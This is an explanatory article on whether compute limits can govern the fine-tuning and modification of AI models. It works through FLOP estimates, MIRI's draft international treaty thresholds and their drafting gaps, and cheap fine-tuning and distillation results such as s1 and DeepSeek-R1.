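# Limits on post-training compute: can a compute cap govern the fine-tuning and later modification of AI models?

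## How AI models are trained, changed afterwards and measured in FLOP

A post-training compute limit caps how much computation anyone may spend on changing an AI model after its initial training. Governments that regulate AI by computing power have mostly looked at the total used to produce a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on providers of models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers and users can keep changing a finished model, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to make it, so some proposals set a separate limit on later training. One is a draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI until people can do it safely. The draft would prohibit post-training above 10^23 operations, according to MIRI's *Considerations for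 setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

### Training a model and changing it later

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters (or weights), in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model combines the tokens with its parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions to predict the next token. During training, software compares that prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

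Pre-training is the first, general round of this process, on a very large dataset that can contain trillions of tokens. Post-training is any later training that changes the parameters. The base model is whichever model post-training starts from.

In fine-tuning, a developer trains the base model on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, called rollouts, instead of from example answers. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

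Inference is running a trained model without changing its parameters, and it also uses computation every time someone asks the model a question. Anyone who wants to modify or run a model needs access to its parameters, or to a company that will do it for them. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so others can easily download and modify them.

### Counting the work in FLOP

One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. People write such large totals as powers of ten, so a limit of 10^23 FLOP is a tenth of a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

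Two approximations cover most of what a regulator needs. For a model with N active parameters and D tokens:

- training takes about 6ND FLOP;
- reading or generating text takes about 2ND FLOP.

The 2 comes from the two operations that the model performs with each parameter for every token. It multiplies the parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains. A forward pass, which is one trip through the whole model, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token. Inference consists only of forward passes, so *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same two FLOP per parameter per token.

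Training adds a backward pass, in which the software traces the prediction error back through the model's layers. At each layer it calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the preceding layer, and how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass. For a layer with n parameters, *TESSERA v2* (2026) counts 2n FLOP per token for the forward pass and 2n for each of the two backward calculations, or 6n in total. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and researchers still treat two FLOP forward and four backward per parameter as the usual convention, for example in *Truncate or Not?* (2026).

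For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, N counts only those active parameters. If a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, the software doesn't have to calculate adjustments for them. This reduces the compute for each frozen parameter from six FLOP per token to four, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

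The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), omits it because it typically took less than 10% of the total. The omission still makes little difference for most models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would require the detailed count.

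Take a model with 70 billion parameters and train it further on 1 billion tokens, something like ten thousand books:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

Running the model on the same text without training it would take a third as much compute, 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. For comparison, *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss open model of that name, gives a figure of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 16,000 times the training compute in the worked example.

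Converting FLOP into chip-time requires knowing utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a workload achieves. Chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or other chips finish. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 195 to 325 trillion FLOP/s per chip in the main training stages of a later 70-billion-parameter version, or 20% to 33% of the nominal maximum of 989 trillion. At those speeds, the worked case needs 15 to 25 days of one chip's time. A model of that size does not fit in a single chip's memory, but 64 such chips running at the same speeds would finish in six to nine hours.

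The same relation gives a second way to estimate training compute, for someone who knows the hardware but not the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers use either the formula above or the product of four terms: the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. The first Apertus run used around 6 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, that would allow 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the reported 6.74 × 10^24 implies a plausible utilisation of about 32%. The methods do not always agree this well, and across 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues examined, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That error is tolerable when the usual thresholds lie a factor of ten apart, but it is awkward for a developer just below one of them.

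### Why regulators use training compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the product of the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Heim and Koessler point out that companies already do this, because large training runs cost millions of dollars and need a budget. Regulators care about what a model can do, so a limit on capability would be more direct, but MIRI objects that nobody knows a model's capabilities until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model would already exist.

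In early work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score of how badly a model predicts the next token. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. This pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude. Heim and Koessler relate loss to risk through a series of correlations: compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

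They still defend a compute threshold, largely on practical grounds. Compute tracks cost. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, at a chip rental price they call rather optimistic, so a threshold that high leaves out students and small firms. It is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A limit on a benchmark score would be easier to evade, since the developer could tune the score.

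Training at scale needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) takes from earlier work on compute governance. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Outsiders can check few other facts about an AI model in this way.

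Regulators and treaty drafters have nevertheless set very different thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range that reflects how little anyone knows about how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. The table compares some of these thresholds with actual amounts of computation.

| Amount of computation | FLOP |
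|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model reads 1 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| One A100 chip runs at full speed for a week | 1.9 × 10^20 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model trains on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 |
| European Commission's indicative line for a "general-purpose" model | 10^23 |
| Pre-training of Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act's presumption of "systemic risk" | 10^25 |
| Training of Llama 3.1 405B | about 3.8 × 10^25 |
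| Reporting line in US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 |

There is a separate dispute over what should happen when a model crosses a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use the threshold as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, then use tests of the model itself to decide what the developer must do. They argue that the cruder the measure, the milder and more reversible the consequence should be. MIRI's draft attaches an outright prohibition to the same crude measure. That makes sense only if one accepts MIRI's premise that the test might come too late, and the disagreement is really about how bad the worst case is.

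### Equal compute, unequal models

The main weakness of the measure is that the same compute can produce very different models. One reason is that 6ND gives only a total, which developers can divide differently between parameters and data. Among the models that the European Commission used to set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, one has 600 million parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, for 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has more than four times as many parameters, 2.6 billion, but trained on about 10 trillion tokens, for 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model's purpose matters even more. The Commission gives examples of models for playing chess, sharpening images and transcribing speech, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, and does not count any of them as general-purpose if that is all they can do.

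Better data and algorithms also get more out of each operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP would after two years allow capabilities that had previously taken about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Distillation can produce a similar model at a much lower cost than other training methods. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes a family of small models trained on the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, and reports competitive multilingual performance at a half to a tenth of the cost of comparable small models. That comparison reasonably excludes the cost of pre-training the larger model, which already existed.

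Most of the case for compute thresholds concerns developers who train a model from scratch. They have to pay for the whole run, find the chips and accept a weaker model if they run short of compute. Someone who downloads Apertus 70B gets a model already trained with 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, far below any threshold in the table. Heim and Koessler recognised that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has since found that capability improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

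A limit on initial training doesn't affect a model that already exists. If the developer kept the parameters private, a government can deal with the one company that holds them. If the developer published them, copies may be on many machines, and each holder can continue from where the original training stopped. Can a limit on the compute they use after that restrict what they turn the model into?

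## The draft treaty's limit on post-training and how the number was chosen

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using published models but stop them from retraining those models on a large scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's text, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence by limiting training, tracking AI chips and restricting some research. The report covers the limit on post-training only in a few definitions, half a sentence in Article IV and a short paragraph of notes. Its main text discusses only the other two limits on training, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and its chart of existing models shows only those two.

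### What counts as post-training

Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. It doesn't cover writing a better prompt, which changes no parameters.

The draft treaty defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". It also counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, whatever form that training takes. Without this addition, someone could train Llama 3.1 405B on another 200 billion tokens of general text, which takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and call it a continuation of pre-training. Under the full definition, that run is post-training and uses nearly five times the limit.

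Developers can't shrink the count by using less precise numbers either. AI chips can perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, and a developer might want to count each 8-bit operation as half. The draft requires developers to use the higher of two totals, the number of operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent.

### Three modifications of different sizes

Article IV sets three compute thresholds. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) needs approval. Post-training above 10^23 FLOP (the Strict Post-training Threshold) is illegal, as is any training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). The table applies these rules to three runs and gives the number of tokens each would cover on a 70-billion-parameter model.

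| Size of run | Tokens on a 70-billion-parameter model | If it modifies an existing model | If it pre-trains a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.4 billion | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 120 billion | Report, approval, monitoring | Report, approval, monitoring |
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 480 billion | Prohibited | Report, approval, monitoring |

The treaty would let developers go ahead with the smallest modifications, provided that any cluster they use with more computing speed than 16 NVIDIA H100s, a common AI chip, is in a monitored facility. According to the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so few hobbyists would exceed that limit by accident.

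At 5 × 10^22 FLOP the requirements become much stricter. Before training starts, the developer's government has to report the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, and provide all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff get supervised access to the data and can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. Inspectors representing the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing at the training facility, and either side can withhold approval or require changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars, so at the same rate these inspections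 would start at runs that use about $50,000 of compute.

The draft treaty prohibits modifying a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP of compute. A government that discovers such a run has to report it and stop it, and the run can resume only if the agency approves. A developer who used the same compute to pre-train a new model could get permission, because pre-training has a higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

A project that breaks the limit is also presumed to aim at superintelligence, because under Article II the parties assume this of any unauthorised AI development that violates Article IV. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, Article XII lets governments respond to credible evidence of such an aim with sanctions or visa bans and, as a last resort, with targeted cyber or military action. A company that exceeds the limit while adapting a model for customer service would therefore face the same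 legal presumption as a secret superintelligence project. Governments would presumably treat the two cases differently, but the possible consequences are severe enough that developers need to know exactly what the limit covers.

### Who can grant exceptions or change the limits

The technical agency can exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with anything else its Director-General considers safe. These exemptions can allow training above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight and can create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's paragraph on exemptions doesn't mention the separate limit on post-training, so a hospital group that wants to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to adapt an open-weight model would have to argue that the general wording covers its project. The group would probably succeed, since an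 exemption that can lift the higher limit should also be able to lift the lower one, but adding a few words to the treaty could settle the matter.

The agency can also change the thresholds. Ordinarily the Director-General proposes a change, and any member of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, can veto it. The Council initially has two members, the United States and China. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it by consensus.

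Suppose a researcher publishes a fine-tuning method that gets ten times as much out of each operation. The Director-General could cut the post-training limit from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP the same day, and governments would have a month to study the method. But if either the United States or China objected at the end of the month, the old limit would return. The emergency power also allows increases, although it is hard to think of a security risk that would call for one. It is unclear from Article III whether the Director-General can reissue the same change after it lapses.

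An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the two powers less control. It proposed a 15-member council that would decide most questions by majority, so one objecting government could not have ended an emergency change. Exemptions needed two-thirds of the council. The rules were also looser for developers, because a run could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency gave notice that it needed longer. The later version changed all of these rules but kept the same three FLOP limits.

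### Why models that already exist need their own limit

MIRI deliberately set its main limit, 10^24 FLOP, below the frontier. Developers had already passed it when MIRI proposed the treaty. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. In the notes to Article IV, Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models had passed 10^25. More models will have passed these levels by the time any treaty takes effect, which MIRI imagined would be one to two years after its proposal.

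Arms control offers precedents for setting a limit below the existing maximum. The authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The authors accept that governments can't scrap a published model in the same way or stop people from using it, but they think the treaty can still stop large modifications because those need many chips for a long time.

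The main limit alone would work badly for these models. If governments added the compute of every modification to that of the original training, DeepSeek-V3 would already be over 10^24 FLOP and nobody could legally fine-tune it. If they counted only the new run, anyone could add almost 10^24 FLOP to the model, a third of what its developer spent. A separate limit avoids both results by letting people adapt existing models for ordinary purposes, but not use them as a head start for a training project on the scale that the treaty permits only for new models.

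The post-training rule fits poorly with MIRI's wider reasoning. MIRI recommends keeping AI capabilities below the pre-treaty frontier because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. A new model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP should stay below that frontier if training methods don't improve. But an existing model may already be at the frontier, and any useful post-training would move it further. MIRI accepts some progress in the most capable models to avoid restricting ordinary users, and the post-training limit alone determines how much.

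### Gaps in the drafting

Article IV prohibits "any post-training run" above the limit, but the treaty doesn't define where one run ends and the next begins. A developer can save the parameters, stop the software, and continue the next day from the same point. If each session counts as a separate run, a developer could do twelve sessions of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which add up to 1.08 × 10^23 and exceed the post-training limit, without reporting any of them, because each is below the 10^22 reporting threshold. Using larger runs would be riskier for the developer, because three runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each need approval, and inspectors who saw the same model a third time could refuse.

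The limit is probably meant to apply to the sum of all training sessions. The notes to Article II describe the thresholds as limits on the "total operations used to train an AI", and the definition of a training run as "any computational process" is broad enough to cover a series of sessions. However, someone looking for a loophole would point out that Article V explicitly forbids governments to split up chip clusters to evade the hardware limit, while Article IV has no equivalent rule for splitting up training.

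The sum is also hard to count because models pass from one developer to another. Suppose a university uses 6 × 10^22 FLOP to improve an open-weight model and publishes the result, and a company then wants to use another 6 × 10^22 FLOP to improve it further. The total would be 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the company would break the law with a run the same size as the university's legal one, and it might not know how much compute the university had used. The treaty would need to specify whose compute counts, and from what date.

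The treaty's text and notes conflict more clearly over whether the limit covers new models. Under Article II, post-training includes any training run after any model's pre-training, so the limit of 10^23 also applies to models created under the treaty. The definition of the limit mentions models from before the agreement, but only as an example. According to the notes to Article IV, however, the prohibition is meant to apply to AIs that predate the treaty.

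Suppose a developer pre-trains a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and then wants to spend 2 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. The total is half of what the treaty allows for a new model. The project could go ahead with approval under the treaty's notes, but the second stage would be illegal under its text. Only the text would bind governments, so the stricter reading should apply unless the text changes. That reading would also encourage developers to do some reinforcement learning earlier, because Article II counts it as pre-training if it comes before any adaptation to a particular task or domain. A developer could then escape the lower post-training limit without using any less compute.

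Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer can use up to 10^23 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 further. If the developer instead trains a new model, with fresh parameters, on DeepSeek-V3's outputs, that training counts as pre-training, and the limit is ten times higher. The larger project would need approval, which inspectors could refuse, but the definitions do not count the new model as a modification of DeepSeek-V3, however similar the two are.

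### Limits in other treaty proposals

Treaty drafters had proposed compute caps before the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* compared eight more recent proposals and found that only the MIRI draft set a FLOP limit on post-training, though four of the eight deal with verification and set no training thresholds.

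The other three that set thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The table gives their limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
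| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that increase capability |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | None |

The prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, which helps explain why only MIRI needed a numerical limit on post-training. In 2025 the largest training runs were below 10^27 FLOP. A treaty with its ceiling there would permit every existing model, so its drafters did not have to decide how to handle models over the limit. At least 50 existing models already exceed MIRI's lower ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues face the same problem on a smaller scale, with about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, but they propose no separate limit for those models.

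Miotti and colleagues would require developers to get a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little compute it takes. This would cover dangerous modifications that take too little compute to be noticed under MIRI's rule. The drawback is that capability is hard to judge before training, which is why MIRI used compute instead.

### Where 10^23 comes from

Scher and colleagues chose the higher limit, 10^24 FLOP, because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer if algorithms improve. They chose the lower limit, 10^22, because models of that size have so far appeared harmless and because hobbyists won't reach it by mistake. They explain why there should be a separate limit between these, but not why it should be 10^23. MIRI doesn't derive that number in its post on choosing the thresholds or in its later summary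 of the agreement. It describes all the thresholds as its current best guess and says that it isn't tied to them.

The treaty's other thresholds mean that the limit on post-training has to lie between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At 10^24, it would add nothing to the general limit on training runs. At 10^22, it would coincide with the Monitored Threshold, and every modification would be either unrestricted or forbidden, with no supervised range in which a hospital or a university could get permission for a larger project. The only whole power of ten between the two is 10^23, which may be the only reason it was chosen. A limit of 3 × 10^22 or 5 × 10^23 would fit the treaty's structure equally well.

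MIRI's reasons for its other limits suggest what it was weighing here. It wants people to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, which argues against a very low limit on post-training. A limit of 10^23 allows a modification more than 200 times larger than the billion-token example in the previous section. Most people who adapt a model to their own documents or customers would use far less compute than that.

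MIRI, by contrast, argues that uncertainty calls for caution. It compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. MIRI calls its main limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP won't be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. The post-training limit involves a different gamble, which MIRI doesn't spell out. The developer starts from the best model that has been published, or that a company already holds, and adds 10^23 FLOP. Whether that is safe depends much more on the model than on the added compute, so arguments about how much compute it takes to build a dangerous model from scratch don't help much in choosing the limit.

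When MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the limits should depend mainly on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, which the commenter considered possible, a limit at that level would be useless and the plan would have to work without one. MIRI acknowledges in the post that higher limits are easier to monitor, but it chose to give this little weight. The objection is especially strong for post-training, because a limit on modification is useful only if inspectors can detect the modifications that matter. If those take 10^21 FLOP, lowering the limit from 10^23 to 3 × 10^22 would not help, because they would still fall below it.

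### What 10^23 FLOP buys

Dividing the limit by 6N, the training compute per token, gives the number of tokens that it allows:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^11 tokens

So a developer could train a dense 70-billion-parameter model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, on about 240 billion tokens, or roughly two million books. A mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters could be trained on 450 billion tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger dense model, on only 41 billion. In each case, the compute would cost about $100,000 at MIRI's price, or about $70,000 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler used.

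These are large amounts for anyone who wants to adapt a model, but small relative to the compute used in its original training. The table compares the limit with the compute that went into several models.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 FLOP as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A new model at the Strict Threshold | 10^24 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | 2% |
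| Apertus 70B | 6.74 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.26% |
| A model on the scale of the largest runs in 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.02% |

The share falls because the limit stays the same while the base grows. Between DeepSeek-V3 and the model in the last row, the share shrinks by a factor of more than 160. A larger model also usually has more active parameters, so each token takes more compute and the same limit covers fewer tokens.

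A fixed limit seems to suit MIRI's purpose, because it allows proportionally the least additional training for the strongest models, which are the closest to being dangerous. A percentage limit would instead allow more compute for modifying models that took more compute to train. If the treaty allowed every developer 3.3% of a model's original training compute, the share that its fixed limit allows for DeepSeek-V3, the owner of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could use about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. That is seventeen times the treaty's limit for training a new model.

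The protection from the falling share depends on how developers use the extra compute. If they used it only to continue pre-training, the limit would be very tight. Under the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, another 10^23 FLOP would lower DeepSeek-V3's loss by less than 0.2%, and that of the largest model in the table by about 0.001%.

People usually post-train a model for other reasons, such as teaching it to follow instructions or solve a particular kind of problem, and this scaling law doesn't predict the results. Even the fivefold gain at the low end of Heim and Koessler's range would make DeepSeek-V3 comparable to a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the treaty's limit for new models. MIRI says researchers don't understand well how post-training compute affects performance. Scher and colleagues warn that a new method that used fine-tuning compute much more efficiently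 would be a major risk to the agreement, and that governments might get little notice of it.

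## Why fine-tuning and distillation add capability cheaply

Supervised fine-tuning can nearly double a model's score on a hard mathematics exam with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that MIRI's limit on post-training allows. It needs so little compute because the base model already has most of the ability the exam requires. The training examples also tend to come from a stronger model, whose training doesn't count towards the total.

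### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of the example responses. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, gives the quantity to minimise, which for a single response is:

loss = −[log p(first token | prompt) + log p(second token | prompt, first token) + …]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A token with probability 0.2 adds 1.6 to the loss, and raising the probability to 0.6 cuts that to 0.5.

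Pre-training uses the same calculation on ordinary text, but fine-tuning needs few examples because it builds on what the base model can already do. The pre-training data contained careful solutions to maths problems, but also wrong guesses and bare answers, and the base model might continue a new problem in any of these styles. Fine-tuning on careful solutions makes that style much more likely. The model doesn't have to learn algebra from these examples, because it learned algebra in pre-training.

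In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", an idea called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics objected that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, and that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much more fine-tuning.

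Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by asking how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task. The program can use the model's parameters, which don't count towards its length. It might contain training examples, a small set of changes to the parameters or a well-written prompt, and its length measures how much information the adaptation adds. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, so the researchers built many programs and used the length of the shortest one as an upper bound.

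The experiments covered three open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on school maths, translation and following instructions. Programs of at most 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. But the results also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because models fresh from pre-training typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores. The required length fell by several orders of magnitude only after the developer had post-trained the models. Someone who fine-tunes a published chat model therefore benefits from two expensive stages of work, the pre-training and the developer's post-training.

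### Adding knowledge takes more data

Fine-tuning can't bring out what a model never learned. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that teaching a model new facts at this stage makes it more likely to invent things. Reasoning seems harder to teach through fine-tuning than style, but easier than facts. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites research which found that models pick up a new format from about 100 examples, but their reasoning keeps improving with more. In the paper's own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, a few examples similarly taught the model how to lay out an answer, and its reasoning improved later, during reinforcement learning.

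Training on more data doesn't necessarily take much compute by the treaty's standards. In the earlier example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on ten thousand books used less than half a percent of the limit. Someone who wanted to add knowledge in a narrow field would probably have more trouble finding good text and getting the model to use it reliably than paying for the chips. The limit would mainly restrict further training across many subjects, with hundreds of billions of tokens.

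### A thousand examples on a 32-billion-parameter model

The best-known demonstration of cheap fine-tuning started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths competitions, and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They threw out badly formatted questions and any that the base model or a smaller version of it could already solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions.

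The 1,000 solutions contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5 × 4.7 × 10^6) ≈ 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP

The estimate is about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.0045% of 10^23. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which could have performed 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time at full speed, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 18%. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could do this outside a monitored facility, because 16 H100s is the largest cluster the draft allows outside one. A developer could repeat the run about 2,200 times before the total reached 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval.

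The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. The base model solved 8 of them (26.7%) and the fine-tuned model, s1, solved 15 (50.0%). The score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, which has 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions at PhD level. Making the model reason for longer before it answered raised the AIME score to 56.7% without additional training.

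Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the ability to reason and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Their data supports this, since by their own grading only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions used for fine-tuning reach the right answer. A model learning facts from these examples would learn many wrong ones, but a wrong solution can still show how to break a problem into steps and check them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also describes reasoning as latent in the pre-trained parameters, but it relies on the same s1 experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

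The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 solutions at random, the model scored 36.7% on AIME. When they picked only for variety of subject, it scored 26.7%, no better than the base model. Training on all 59,029 examples took 56 times as many chip-hours as training s1 on the best 1,000, but the resulting model solved only one more AIME problem. The 1,000-example runs were all roughly the same size, yet their gains ranged from zero to 23 percentage points, and a regulator who saw only the FLOP counts couldn't have told them apart.

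### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did the same kind of training on a much larger scale. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had acquired its skill mainly through reinforcement learning, which the next section covers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company collected about 600,000 worked solutions from a partly trained version of the model, keeping only correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks. The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on two or three passes over this set, without any reinforcement learning.

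For the 32-billion-parameter student, two passes come to:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (2 × 4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP

Three passes would take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 30% utilisation could do either in four to six days. Even the 70-billion-parameter student took at most about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, so none of the six students would have needed a report or approval under MIRI's draft.

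The table compares s1 with the distilled model. DeepSeek started from the plain pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, so the first row only approximates the distilled model's scores before distillation. The two s1 rows come from runs that capped how long the model could reason, which changes some scores by up to a point.

| Model | Examples | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
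|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | None | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^18 | 0.0045% | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| s1 method, all examples | 59,029 | about 2.5 × 10^20 | 0.25% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |
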